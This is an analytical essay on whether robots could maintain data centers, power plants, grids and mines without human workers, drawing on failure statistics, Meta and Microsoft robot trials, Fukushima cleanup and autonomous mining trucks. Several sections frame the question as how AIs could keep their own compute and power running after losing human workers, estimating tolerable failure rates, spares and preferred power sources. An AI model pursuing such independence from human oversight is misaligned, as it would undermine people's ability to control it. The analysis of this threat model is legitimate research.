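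Results improved much more when a language model supervised a trained controller. The controller, a vision-language-action model called MolmoAct, proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, change or replace it. Even older language models then completed a meaningful share of the kitchen tasks. But MolmoAct did better without supervision. Mythos Preview reduced MolmoAct's performance more than some weaker models did because it too often overruled proposals that would have worked.

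Supervision was more useful on unfamiliar tasks. The researchers devised three that MolmoAct could never complete alone. Several newer language models stopped following MolmoAct's proposals when they were failing, and Mythos Preview solved a significant portion of the tasks. Repairs often go wrong in ways nobody has recorded, so this ability may matter more for maintenance than a high score on familiar tasks.

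AI models made some odd mistakes when they supervised a trained walking controller on a real four-legged robot. Grok 4.1 Fast mistook a reflection in a glass door for the table it was looking for and sent the robot charging at the door. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly judged that a trash can was safely to one side, so the robot walked into the can and dragged it along with one leg. None of the models the researchers tried completed one loop of an office hallway, because each lost track of where it was or misjudged a turn. A small child could walk that loop, and an office floor is much easier to cross than the inside of a power plant.

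These experiments suggest that an intelligent AI needs a good controller more than it needs to move each joint itself. People collected the data and trained the controllers used in the supervision tests. An AI without human help would have to make its own controller for each new machine. When Berman and colleagues gave language models a graphics processor and four hours to train controllers for legged robots, GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview trained the best ones for the four-legged robot. None of the models produced a controller that could get the humanoid onto its feet.

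## Repairing data centers

A data center is one of the easier places for a robot to work because it has flat floors, steady lighting and identical racks. If robots can't take over repairs there, they are unlikely to do so in a mine or an old power plant.

### How often the hardware fails

Some of the best recent figures on interruptions come from Meta. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) describe a training job that ran on about 32,000 GPUs. It had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, or about nine a day in total if each server held eight GPUs, which is typical.

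Frequent failures in AI training are mostly an effect of scale rather than poor hardware, because this kind of training needs every GPU to work at the same moment. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on the software that lets GPUs exchange data, gives the example of a cluster of 100,000 GPUs with one network link each. If a link runs for five years on average, or about 43,800 hours, before it fails, the cluster will lose a link about every 26 minutes.

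Failure rates differ between clusters. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) notes that Meta's training run for Llama 3, released in 2024, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs. That is about 3.8 a day per 1,000 servers, so Meta seems to have cut its rate by around 40 percent since then. Lablup, which makes GPU management software, studied a much smaller cluster of 504 newer GPUs in 2025. It recorded 17 failures in 55 days, or 4.9 a day per 1,000 servers, though 17 failures are too few to give a precise rate.

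Meta's figure may also be too low for the largest clusters. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes, nearly three times as often per server as the job on 32,000 GPUs.

### How many failures need hands

Salpekar and colleagues attribute 78 percent of the interruptions to hardware. Memory built into the GPUs was the largest single cause, at 23 percent, followed by devices on the server's internal connections, at 18 percent. Network switches and cables caused 5 percent, and cooling only 0.3 percent.

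A hardware failure doesn't always require someone to touch the hardware. Lablup lists how to respond to each Nvidia GPU error code. If a GPU has dropped off its server's internal connection, the server needs a reboot. Some link errors need a GPU reset, and a memory error that the chip has contained needs only a restart of the program. Software can do all of these remotely. At Meta, software also found faulty servers and removed them from the job. A growing number of drive failures there came from a bug in the drives' own code.

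*Leto* (2026), a paper on restarting interrupted training, cites data showing that restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7 percent of failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance and 73 percent in a study of 256 GPUs. The rest needed a reset, a repair or a new part. A reset doesn't need a technician either, so only some of the remaining failures did.

Some machines keep failing until somebody works on them. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators left a server out of a job. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month in its AI clusters, and that many of those failures required manufacturer repairs.

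The hard part of the most time-consuming repairs at Meta was finding the fault. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions, in which training produced wrong numbers, to seven servers. Each investigation took several hours to several days. Binder assumes that an AGI could do this diagnostic part of repair.

### What technicians do

The manual work in a network repair can get harder from one attempt to the next. *Self-maintaining [networked] systems* (Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes how technicians at Microsoft deal with a link that has failed or keeps cutting out. They start with the transceiver, a small module that converts electrical signals to light and back in an optical link. They pull it out, wait a few seconds and push it back in, which works surprisingly often.

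If the fault returns, a technician cleans the transceiver and the end of the optical cable. One cable can hold eight or more fibers, and the technician has to inspect each one separately because a speck of dirt can interrupt the signal. If cleaning doesn't help, the technician replaces the transceiver and then the cable, which usually means laying a new one in the channels beside and above the racks. As a last resort, the technician replaces the network card or the switch.

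Most physical repairs take days from the first report, and only urgent ones take hours. Hong and colleagues add that repairs can cause new faults, because a technician who moves cables aside to reach a port may disturb the signals in them. A robot's success rate at its task therefore doesn't fully measure its usefulness, since it could seat one plug correctly while loosening others.

The most detailed list of the rest of the work is in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), which plans the upkeep of a hypothetical one-megawatt data center in orbit, where robots would do the repairs. Turyshev, who works at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, stresses that his failure rates are design assumptions rather than measurements.

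| Part to replace or repair | Assumed unplanned repairs per megawatt each year | Assumed robot hours per repair |
|---|---|---|
| Compute modules | 24 | 1 to 1.5 |
| Storage modules | 21 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Transceivers | 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Network switches | 3.2 | 1 to 2 |
| Power converters and distribution units | 3.8 | 2.5 to 6 |
| Pumps, valves and cooling controllers | 3.4 | 2 to 8 |
| Everything else, including batteries, solar panels and the robots themselves | 4.8 | 2.5 to 20 |

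The total is about 70. Most of the repairs are quick swaps of small parts, because Turyshev assumes that a robot exchanges a whole compute module. In an ordinary server, a technician might instead open the case and replace one stick of memory, a processor or a power supply. Power supplies are usually easy to swap, since many slide out of the back. A processor sits under a heat sink or cold plate and has fragile contacts, so it would be easier for a robot to replace the whole server.

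Power and cooling equipment accounts for a tenth of the repairs in Turyshev's list but almost a quarter of the hours. In data centers on the ground, it includes heavy pumps, backup generators, and switchgear, which connects and disconnects electrical circuits. A fault in this equipment also matters more than a fault in a server, because it can stop hundreds of servers at once.

In 2023, a dip in the grid's voltage shut down cooling units at a Microsoft data center, and there weren't enough people on site to restart them, according to the trade publication DCD. The temperature rose until an automated system turned off servers to protect them. Restarting a cooling unit takes no dexterity, and DCD points out that Microsoft could have designed the system to do it automatically. Some manual work in data centers exists only because nobody has had a strong enough reason to remove it.

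### Robots that patrol and carry

Robots already do regular work in data centers, but mostly they look at things and move them. Fortune (2026) reports that four-legged robots patrol data centers, navigate on their own, film day and night, and alert people to intruders. Boston Dynamics, which makes Spot, the best-known of these robots, says interest from data centers rose enormously within a year, though this is a seller's account of demand.

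Meta has robots that carry racks and others that track inventory. The carriers are motorized carts that can move a loaded rack weighing up to 1,500 kilograms, according to TechRadar's *Facebook is trialing robots that can autonomously move massive computer racks*, which covered an early demonstration. The carts now work at several sites.

These jobs are mostly navigation, which robots handle better than repairs. A patrol robot may detect a leaking pump, but a technician still has to replace the seal.

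### Meta's repair trials

In August 2026, WIRED reported that Meta was trying out robots for repairs as well. The report relied on interviews with current and former Meta workers, and Meta declined to comment on the trials. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) summarizes the findings.

At Meta's campus in Altoona, Iowa, two robots from Watney Robotics, each with two arms, have been practicing cable work since June 2025. They are still slower than technicians, and people supervise them. Meta is also testing Kinova's Gen3 arm to turn servers off and on again. At Meta's Prometheus data center in New Albany, Ohio, machines from ABB reseat components. Techstrong IT describes these machines as four-wheeled vehicles that carry a six-jointed arm.

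The simplest device in use is a mechanical finger that presses the power button on a Mac Mini or similar computer when someone sends it a command. It stays in one place and needs no intelligence, but it saves a technician a walk across the building.

WIRED's sources listed many problems with the robots Meta already uses. The inventory robots have trouble with corners and cables on the floor. Their cameras capture only shades of gray, so the robots can't tell a green indicator light from a red one. Workers complained that robots spent a lot of time recharging. People also have to open doors for the robots and guide them between buildings, according to tbreak's summary of the report.

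None of these problems requires a breakthrough. Color cameras are cheap, and builders can install automatic doors. The problems remain three years after Meta first showed these robots, which suggests that the company has had little need to fix them while people are around to help. An AI without human workers would need someone to have fixed them all beforehand.

Cabling is a more serious obstacle. Meta has concluded internally that robots aren't ready for the dense cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems, which are among the machines AI companies most want. Helen Oleynikova, who runs Exclaim Robotics, told WIRED that the field had "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution."

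One Meta worker estimated that a robot able to swap cables successfully could take over up to 80 percent of the workload in some roles. This is the most widely repeated number from the report, but it is not a forecast by Meta, and no robot has achieved it. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* turned it into a worry that robots could replace 80 percent of technicians. That doesn't follow, because the site would still need people for the remaining fifth of the work.

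Meta says it needs more workers and trains thousands of people a year in electrical, mechanical and plumbing work. But *Meta Tests Robots That Could Replace Human Workers at Data Centres* (Sheera, 2026) repeats a WIRED quote from another worker, who said Meta now wanted "smart hands", people just capable enough to follow an AI's instructions. If that worker is right, Meta is moving toward what Davidson and Hadshar expect, which is that AI takes over the expertise before robots take over the labor.

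### One connector at a time

For *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (2026), He, Laufer and colleagues at Analog Devices, a chip company that also makes sensors for robots, built a board that imitates the front of a network switch. Their robot arm had to grasp a fiber-optic connector, unplug it, press it against a cleaning pad and plug it back in.

The team trained the arm on about 100 human demonstrations of each phase and gave each version of the system 48 attempts. With one camera on its wrist, the arm both grasped and reinserted the connector in 36 percent of attempts. Adding a second camera that showed the whole scene raised this to 76 percent. The improvement came from better information, with no change to the hand, which fits Cotra's view of what holds robots back.

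However, He and colleagues ran every trial at the lowest difficulty level, with all the other ports empty. They explain that their two-fingered gripper isn't dexterous enough to handle a connector tightly surrounded by others. In a real switch, the gap between cables can be less than a millimeter. Better cameras wouldn't help the fingers fit, so the hand could limit what the robot can do on a full switch, as Lee would expect.

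Hong and colleagues describe a robot, designed by Microsoft, with a slim gripper that slides between cables, gently pushes them apart and takes hold of the transceiver without pressing on the fiber. The robot can pass the transceiver to a cleaning machine, which inspects eight fibers in under 30 seconds, faster than a well-trained person. The whole operation takes a few minutes. If the machine can't confirm that the parts are clean, it sends a request for human help.

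Microsoft's *CRAFT* page, which presents the robotics team's recent work, shows harder jobs. A robot removes and replaces all the connectors on a switch for Nvidia's GB200 system, the predecessor of the one Meta considers too hard. It finds the port by measuring the force on the plug. In another demonstration, one arm parts the cables with a tool modeled on chopsticks while a second arm inserts a transceiver. Microsoft claims a high success rate for the connectors but gives no figure.

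These results go beyond the easily reached ports in Epoch AI's review, but they are still demonstrations, and they cover the middle of the list of network repairs rather than the end. In 2024, Hong and colleagues were not yet trying to have robots lay new cables, and they expected a fully self-maintaining data center to be many years away.

They also didn't expect humanoids to do the work. They preferred many small machines that share common parts, because these are cheaper, easier to repair and able to work high on a rack. Turyshev also chooses specialized machines. He wants a mechanism like the one in an automated library to change the compute modules, because a machine with fewer ways to move is easier to test and repeats its motions more precisely. The slow progress of humanoids may therefore not matter much, at least in data centers.

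### Designing the work away

Spare machines make repairs less urgent. Lablup's cluster used 60 servers for training and kept three in reserve, so a job could move to a spare when a server failed. Meta has gone further by changing its training method so that a fault stops only the group of GPUs that contains it. Under the old method, a job on 100,000 GPUs would spend 10 of every 18 minutes recovering from the latest failure, leaving 44 percent of the time for useful training. Salpekar and colleagues say the new method raises that share to 80 percent.

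Spare hardware makes repair robots much more practical because it lets repairs wait. If a broken server can wait until next week, it hardly matters that a robot takes five times as long as a technician. But Hong and colleagues say that a spare network link for every link in a GPU cluster would be too expensive and use too much energy.

Microsoft took this approach to an extreme with Project Natick. In 2018 it sank a sealed container of 864 servers off the Orkney Islands in Scotland, where nobody could repair them, and raised it two years later. Microsoft reported that the servers had failed at about one-eighth the rate of a similar group on land. It suspected that they lasted longer partly because the container held dry nitrogen instead of air and partly because nobody was inside to bump into the equipment. The second explanation agrees with Hong and colleagues' point about technicians disturbing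 cables.

Project Natick shows that some servers can run for two years without hands-on maintenance, but not that a modern AI cluster could. Natick used ordinary servers, which draw much less power than racks of AI chips and don't all have to work at once. The sea also cooled them, and people on shore maintained the power supply.

Many newer AI racks use liquid cooling, which makes servers harder to remove. A technician has to disconnect a coolant line as well as the power and data connections, without dripping coolant on the electronics. Guide pins like those Binder proposes would help a robot line up these connections. Turyshev's design uses couplings that seal when disconnected and valves that shut off one section at a time. The robot has to hold a module before undoing any connection, so that if an attempt fails, the module stays secure and the robot can safely try again.

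Other designers are trying to eliminate the cables. ServerNews' *Meta внедряет роботов в ЦОД для замены людей* (2026), a Russian account of the WIRED report, mentions that SoftBank has proposed cable-free racks that machines could service. It adds that Nvidia's racks now arrive more fully assembled and need much less manual work. Such changes would help most in new buildings, since robots in existing data centers would still have to handle the cables already there.

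### A hundred megawatts without technicians

Turyshev's figure of 70 repairs per megawatt each year makes it possible to estimate how reliable robots would have to be. A 100-megawatt data center, which is large but much smaller than the biggest, would need about 7,000 repairs a year, or 19 a day.

Unlike hardware on the ground, orbital hardware faces radiation, but it sits in modules that engineers have designed for robots. Only about 3 of the 70 repairs involve equipment that a data center on Earth wouldn't have, such as radiator panels and the controls that keep a spacecraft pointing the right way.

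Meta's figures offer a check from the ground. If each GPU and its share of the other equipment draws 1.5 kilowatts, a megawatt runs about 83 servers with eight GPUs each. At 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, that gives

83 × (2.3 ÷ 1,000) × 365 ≈ 70 interruptions a year.

The close agreement is a coincidence, because the two numbers measure different things. Meta counted every failure that stopped training, including those that a restart could clear. If restarts fixed the same share as in the two studies that *Leto* cites, between 19 and 54 failures per megawatt would remain. IBM's rate of 2 to 5 percent a month would come to between 20 and 50, if it refers to servers. But Meta didn't count faults that don't interrupt training, such as the loss of one of two power supplies. So 5 to 20 repairs a day seems a reasonable guess for 100 megawatts.

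Besides these unplanned repairs, Turyshev expects robots to replace aging parts on a schedule, which brings the total to about 400 operations per megawatt each year. The table shows how many jobs robots would leave unfinished at 100 megawatts.

| Share of jobs that robots complete | Unplanned repairs left each year | Jobs left each year, with planned replacements |
|---|---|---|
| 76% (the best result of He and colleagues) | about 1,700 | about 9,600 |
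| 95% | about 350 | about 2,000 |
| 99% | about 70 | about 400 |
| 99.9% | about 7 | about 40 |

If robots succeeded 95 percent of the time, they would leave roughly one unplanned repair a day for a person. Turyshev wants no more than one operation in 1,000 to need outside help, and preferably one in 10,000. These rates apply after a robot has retried, changed its tool or called another robot, so first attempts can fail much more often. But a robot that has failed twice on the same connector will probably fail again.

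The table also helps explain why better robots might not remove the need for people on site. Turyshev's unplanned repairs would take between 8,700 and 17,200 robot hours a year at 100 megawatts. If people worked at the same speed, the repairs would occupy five to ten full-time employees. But keeping even one person on site around the clock all year takes about five full-time employees. An owner who wanted someone there for the one daily repair that robots couldn't do would therefore save little by improving the robots from 95 to 99 percent. This applies Lee's argument about the last 1 percent to a single building.

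If AIs lost their human workers, the effect of a repair that robots couldn't finish would depend on what had broken. Turyshev assumes that 12 percent of compute modules fail each year. A 100-megawatt center would have 20,000 modules, so about 2,400 would fail annually. If robots replaced 95 percent of those and abandoned the rest, the center would lose 120 modules a year, or 0.6 percent of its computing power, which AIs could tolerate for decades.

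Operators couldn't leave faults in power and cooling equipment unrepaired, as they could with servers. Turyshev's figures imply about 720 repairs a year to pumps, valves, converters and distribution units. If robots completed 95 percent of them, 36 would remain undone each year, and a few faults in critical equipment could shut down a whole hall. Backup pumps and parallel circuits would delay that, but each unrepaired fault would use up some of that spare capacity. Nearly all the robot trials so far deal with servers and cables, where failure matters least. Robots would have to show that they can replace a heavy pump or a damaged circuit breaker before anyone could conclude that a data center could run without people.

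The robots would also need spare parts. Keeping all 20,000 compute modules in service for five years would take about 12,000 spares. Without them, a little more than half of the modules would still be working after five years, provided the power and cooling kept working.

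## Operating power plants and mines

Even if robots could fix every server in a data center, it would still need power and, eventually, parts made from mined materials. At both power plants and mines, machines do much of the routine work and people do the repairs. This is partly because robots navigate much better than they handle objects, as Epoch AI found.

### What keeps a power plant staffed

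Control systems can start a gas turbine, match its output to demand and shut it down if it overheats, and an operator can supervise this from another city. Plants need people mainly because parts wear out. The table compares four ways to power an AI's data centers. Its staff numbers are accurate only to an order of magnitude, since plants vary in size and many share crews or hire contractors.

| Power source | What runs by itself | What needs hands | Typical staff |
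|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | Fuel delivery by pipeline, starting, stopping, adjusting output | Worn turbine blades and burners, leaking boiler tubes, pumps, valves | Dozens |
| Nuclear | Holding output steady, emergency shutdown | Refueling, inspections, and repairs to pumps and valves during planned outages | Hundreds |
| Hydroelectric | Starting, stopping, controlling the flow of water | Debris at the water intake, bearings, seals, generator windings | Few, sometimes none on site |
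| Solar with batteries | Generating, charging, discharging | Failed inverters and battery modules, broken panels, cleaning, cutting grass | Few, often none on site |

Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five employees, so an owner saves a good deal by having no one on duty. Many hydroelectric stations and solar farms run this way. They still need mechanics, but fewer of them, because the mechanics travel between several sites.

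Nobody has to carry fuel in a gas plant, but hot combustion gas slowly damages the turbine blades. The owner periodically shuts the plant down for a planned outage, when a crew lifts off the turbine's casing with a crane, replaces the worn parts and reassembles the turbine with very small gaps between the moving and fixed pieces. Many gas plants also use the hot exhaust to make steam for a second turbine. If a boiler tube leaks, a welder has to reach it, cut out the damaged piece and weld in a new one.

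Robots can already inspect the inside of boilers and cooling towers. The Elios 3, a $29,000 drone, can survive collisions and fly inside them without GPS. According to Epoch AI, it records video and makes 3D scans as it flies. People no longer have to climb in to look for damage, but someone still has to go in to weld a damaged tube.

Hydroelectric plants burn no fuel and don't run very hot. Their turbines turn slowly and have fairly few parts, though some of those parts are under water or deep inside a dam. Small robot submarines could probably help inspect the underwater parts. One in Epoch AI's review, the $45,000 Hydrus, works down to 300 meters and can film underwater pipes that divers would otherwise check. It runs for two hours on a charge and, like the drone, doesn't make repairs.

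A nuclear reactor runs for a year or two on one load of fuel and then has to stop so that workers can replace some of it. Cranes move the fuel under water, which shields people from the radiation. The owner uses the same shutdown to inspect and repair equipment that nobody can reach while the reactor is running. Moving the fuel is one of the easier parts of the shutdown to automate, because the fuel assemblies all have the same shape and engineers designed them for cranes to lift.

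### Fukushima, where people cannot take over

Lee's argument about the last 1 percent of a job assumes that owners can always send a person. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, where three reactors melted down after a tsunami in March 2011, radiation keeps people away from the worst damage. The cleanup has been slow, and lack of money doesn't explain it, since Insurance Journal (2024) puts the expected cost at around 23 trillion yen, or $149 billion.

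The plant's owner, TEPCO, has had some success removing fuel that didn't melt. In August 2026 it began to remove spent fuel from the storage pool at reactor 2 with a remote-controlled crane. According to the Japan Times' *Tepco begins removal of radioactive spent fuel from Fukushima No. 2 reactor* (2026), TEPCO had moved seven of the 587 assemblies when it announced the work and hoped to finish by the end of its 2028 fiscal year.

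The melted fuel is far more difficult. It mixed with metal and hardened, and about 880 tonnes of the mixture now lie in the three damaged reactors. TEPCO has removed about 0.9 grams in two attempts, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor*. That is roughly a billionth of the total. On the first attempt, in 2024, the company used a device like a fishing rod with a claw on the end, and suspended the work when a camera failed.

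TEPCO meant these attempts as trials, so the weight of the samples is little indication of how fast a full operation could go. World Nuclear News' *Fuel debris removal from Fukushima reactors delayed* reports that the full operation will start in 2037 at the earliest, several years later than planned. According to PBS's *Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant faces new delay in removing melted fuel debris* (2025), TEPCO says it needs 12 to 15 years of preparation at reactor 3, including reducing radiation and constructing new buildings.

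On October 2, 2026, after four postponements, TEPCO put a much more capable robot arm into reactor 2, according to Yomiuri Shimbun's *福島第一原発２号機 新装置「ロボットアーム」で内部調査を開始* (2026). The arm weighs 4.6 tonnes and extends to 22 meters. It has to cut through rails and cables with a jet of water and grit before it maps the inside of the reactor and collects a few more grams of fuel. TEPCO expects the work to take about six months.

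According to TEPCO's *Unit 2 PCV Internal Investigation/Status of Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval* (2026), the arm enters through an opening with a gap of only 10 to 20 millimeters. Operators in a remote control room start movement programs already tested on a full-size copy of the opening, and follow the arm's position on camera and in virtual reality. With the fishing-rod device, people on site had to adjust the position by hand, so the new arm removes some of the human work near the reactor.

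The arm sits in a large metal box with a second, two-armed robot, which operators control directly to change the long arm's tools and cameras. The cameras will need replacing because radiation destroys them. When TEPCO tested the original cameras, it couldn't confirm that they withstood as much radiation as the manufacturer claimed, and it could no longer get spares. The model it chose instead won't survive the whole job, so operators plan to swap the cameras as they go. They can do this because engineers prepared for this particular failure.

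In July 2026, during checks at the plant, a brake in one of the arm's joints unexpectedly failed to release, which caused much more trouble. Each joint has a brake that holds it still when the power is off. A permanent magnet grips a metal plate until the power comes on, when an electromagnet cancels the magnet's pull and a spring draws the plate away, freeing the joint. TEPCO had replaced the drives in the joints during the latest maintenance and tested them both separately and in the assembled arm.

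Engineers checked the control signals, cables and voltage and found nothing wrong. They tried a higher voltage and then shook the motor, but the brake stayed stuck. They concluded that the motor needed replacing, and the company had to reconsider its schedule. The arm was still outside the reactor at the time. If the motor at the arm's tip fails inside, TEPCO plans to cut off the tip, pull out the rest and end the investigation. If it can't withdraw the arm at all, it will consider cutting the arm away.

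Robots that only had to look around have done better. In March 2026, TEPCO flew small drones 21 times inside the containment of reactor 3 and used the video to make a 3D map. It showed what seems to be a hole up to three meters wide in the bottom of the reactor's steel vessel, according to Kommersant's *В корпусе третьего реактора «Фукусимы-1» обнаружили трехметровую прожженную дыру* (2026).

An ordinary power plant would be much easier for robots because its equipment matches the drawings, its cranes work, and radiation doesn't ruin the cameras. TEPCO also has to be unusually careful, since an accident could spread contamination. Even so, despite fifteen years of strong need and generous funding, people have not built robots that can do unfamiliar heavy work inside a reactor without long human preparation. Cotra might reply that those robots never had a very intelligent AI to control them.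 Such an AI could shorten the planning and testing, but it wouldn't have freed the brake.

### Lines, transformers and trees

If the power plant is far from the data center, AIs would also have to maintain the grid between them. Epoch AI lists power line inspection among the jobs that robots already do commercially, so a drone could find cracked insulators, which crews typically have to replace. To replace one, a worker has to go up to the line, take the weight of the wire off the old insulator and fit a new one. If the power stays on, the worker must also avoid touching anything that would let current flow to the ground. That danger gives utilities a good reason to use a robot, even a slow one.

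Transformers, which change the voltage, fail less often but are much harder to replace. A large one can weigh hundreds of tons. A crew has to bring it in on a special vehicle, slide it onto its foundation, connect it, fill it with oil and test it. Machines already do the lifting, but people guide the load and make the connections. The manufacturer may also have to build the replacement to order, so an AI without people would be safer with spares already in place.

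Even if no equipment failed, trees would grow toward the wires, and utilities would have to cut them back along the whole length of a line. Cutting branches is the kind of coarse work Binder expects robots to manage, but the ground is uneven, every tree is different, and a falling branch can damage the line.

Distance makes all these jobs harder. The best four-legged robots run for about two hours on a charge, according to Epoch AI. At a walking pace of 5 kilometers an hour, one could travel at most 5 kilometers along a line before turning back, which would leave no time for work. Another vehicle would have to carry it to the fault and recharge it there.

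An AI could avoid most of the grid by putting its data center next to its power plant. The site would still need transformers and switchgear, but it would need no long power lines and almost no tree trimming.

### Why a solar farm can wait for repairs

Solar with batteries would probably need the least labor of the four power sources. It has no fuel supply to maintain and no large spinning machine. The panels can last for decades, as Byrnes assumed in his salvage thought experiment. The inverters, which turn the panels' direct current into the alternating current that most equipment uses, are likely to fail sooner, and the batteries gradually lose capacity.

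A bigger advantage is that a solar farm consists of many similar units working side by side. Suppose a farm has 100 inverters, and each runs for ten years on average before it fails at random. If nobody repairs any of them, the expected share still working after *t* years is

e^(−t/10)

or about 90 percent after one year and 61 percent after five. A gas plant with a single turbine that was equally reliable would have a 61 percent chance of still running after five years and a 39 percent chance of producing nothing. The average output is the same, but AIs could plan for a slow decline by switching off some of their chips. They couldn't plan around a sudden and complete loss of power.

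The solar farm would still have frequent faults. With 100 inverters and an assumed life of ten years each, one would fail about every five weeks. But none of these repairs would be urgent, and if a robot replaced nine out of ten failed inverters, the farm would lose only about 1 percent of its capacity a year. Replacing an inverter that comes as a sealed module is also more like changing a server than rebuilding a turbine. A different inverter life would change how long the farm could go without repairs, but not the comparison with a single turbine.

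This argument works only for faults that are independent of each other. A hailstorm could break thousands of panels in an afternoon, and a failed transformer could cut off the whole farm. A lasting power supply would need at least two connections between the farm and the data center, with spare equipment already installed. Weak batteries would matter less, because the AIs could run fewer chips at night.

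Building a solar farm also seems well suited to robots. The panels are nearly identical and stand in long rows, and most of the work is lifting each one into position, fastening it and plugging it in. The job would still take many robots, and someone would have to make the panels.

Hydroelectric power probably comes second. It also needs no fuel, but it depends on a suitable river and often on a few large turbines. Gas ranks well below it because the AIs would have to maintain wells and pipelines as well as the plant. Nuclear fuel lasts longer than a tank of gas, but a reactor needs the largest workforce of the four and shuts down every year or two for a lot of varied manual work.

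### How a mine runs trucks without drivers

Mines already use some of the largest mobile robots in the world. In an autonomous haulage system, software directs a fleet of driverless trucks that carry rock from the shovel to a crusher or dump. Komatsu, a Japanese manufacturer, has sold such a system since 2008. Equipment World's *How Komatsu's autonomous haul trucks work* (2018) describes a visit to the company's test site in Arizona.

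Each truck has GPS, gyroscopes, radar, lasers and a wireless link. One program, called Dispatch, tracks the fleet and decides where each truck loads and unloads. Another, called FrontRunner, guides the trucks along their routes and controls traffic at junctions. The system also tracks vehicles that have drivers and surrounds every vehicle with an imaginary safety zone. It gives a warning when two zones overlap, and a truck stops if its sensors detect an obstacle. People in the control room or in any of the vehicles can press a button that stops the whole driverless fleet.

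In 2018, a good control-room operator could manage up to 30 driverless trucks. At that rate, the 78 driverless trucks at Roy Hill, an Australian iron ore mine, would need three operators at a time, or about 15 employees to cover every hour of the year. If each truck had a driver and ran day and night, the mine would need about 390 drivers.

The trucks manage this partly because mining companies can rebuild their roads to suit them, whereas Waymo's cars have to deal with streets designed for human drivers. Komatsu asks for wide, well-maintained roads, fixed routes, Y-shaped junctions that let trucks keep their speed, and barriers that keep other traffic out. It also told Equipment World that on-site support staff were critical.

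Driverless mining trucks have a good safety record by the industry's own measures. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024), a University of Queensland white paper, cites an analysis of Jimblebar, a BHP mine in Australia, which found that the rate of truck incidents fell by more than 90 percent over the four years in which the mine introduced driverless trucks. In *Cat® Minestar™ Command for Hauling Manages the Autonomous Ecosystem*, Caterpillar claims that in more than 11 years no one had reported an injury caused by its trucks while they were driving themselves.

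The number of autonomous trucks is growing fast. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counts 5,684 at surface mines worldwide in July 2026. GlobalData's earlier counts are in its *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, July 2024* (2024) and GlobeNewswire's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector* (2025), and Mining Technology gives the 2024 figure for China.

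| July | Worldwide | China | Everywhere else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,080 | 562 | 1,518 |
| 2025 | 3,832 | 2,090 | 1,742 |
| 2026 | 5,684 | 3,843 | 1,841 |

These totals include "autonomous-ready" trucks, which may still have drivers. Almost all the growth is in China, where the number rose nearly sevenfold in two years. Elsewhere it rose by only 6 percent in the latest year, perhaps because the mines that stood to gain most had already converted.

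Manufacturers' figures also show rapid growth. Komatsu (2026) commissioned its 1,000th driverless truck in April. It had 130 in operation in 2018, though the newer figure counts every truck it has ever commissioned. Its customers have moved 11.5 billion tonnes of material with its driverless trucks. EACON, a Chinese company, says it has delivered more than 3,000 trucks, according to the mining trade publication Skillings.

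According to Mining Technology, China's CHN Energy had 509 autonomous trucks in July 2025, BHP had 360 and Rio Tinto had 305. Baishihu, a Chinese coal mine, had 420. More than 90 percent of Rio Tinto's trucks in the Pilbara, an iron ore region of Western Australia, are autonomous, according to Evans in *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce*. The company coordinates them from a control center near Perth, more than 1,500 kilometers away.

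Mining as a whole is much less automated than these fleets. Another Mining Technology article cites an estimate that 4.2 percent of the industry's trucks, surface drills and underground loaders are autonomous, ready to be made autonomous, or remotely controlled.

### What people still do at such a mine

Evans explains that haulage was relatively easy to automate because trucks repeat the same routes in a controlled area. Drilling, blasting and maintenance are less predictable. Some work beyond truck haulage has still been automated. Rio Tinto's control center also coordinates driverless trains and autonomous drills, and Komatsu now makes driverless trucks that spray water on the roads. But people still have to look after all these machines.

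Mechanics change the trucks' oil and filters, repair leaking hydraulic hoses and replace worn brakes. They also change the tires, which on the biggest trucks are much taller than a person. One worker holds the wheel with a machine like a large forklift while others undo and tighten the nuts. Changing tires should be one of the easier jobs for robots because the parts are heavy but standard and the workshop floor is flat. Finding a leak behind an engine is harder because the mechanic often has to work by touch.

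The rock then goes through a crusher, whose steel lining wears away and needs replacing. The parts are heavy and most of the work doesn't require fine precision, but rock can jam the machine in a different way each time. Conveyors then carry the crushed rock long distances. If a belt tears, a crew has to stop it, clean and patch the damaged part, and clear away the spilled rock.

People also prepare the explosives that loosen the rock. After a machine drills a pattern of holes, workers lower a detonator into each one, fill the hole with explosive from a truck and connect the detonators so they fire in the right order. Most holes are alike, which should help a robot, but some collapse or fill with water. A mistake can leave live explosive in the rock that a shovel is about to dig.

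Most of these machines depend on one another. Salini Krishnan points out that at Salobo, a mine in Brazil that is introducing driverless trucks, having more trucks available helps only if the shovels can load them, the crushers can take the extra rock and the processing plant can keep up. A mine with 78 trucks can carry on when one breaks down without blocking the others, but if its only crusher breaks down, the trucks soon have nowhere to unload.

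### How automation changed the workforce

Automation has created some jobs at Australian mines while removing others. BHP planned to automate all 41 trucks at its South Flank mine, which also required converting about 180 other pieces of equipment. It expected to create up to 60 roles and lose none, according to S&P Global. The company promised 41 new permanent roles and no redundancies when automating 20 trucks at its Newman East mine. A BHP manager quoted in Australian Mining said many drivers had moved into control room jobs and that truck maintenance and fueling offered new opportunities.

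If each truck ran around the clock and needed five drivers, automation at the two mines would have replaced about 300 driving jobs and created about 100 others, removing perhaps two-thirds of the work directly connected with driving. This estimate is rough, because trucks don't run all the time and BHP may have counted roles it would have added anyway.

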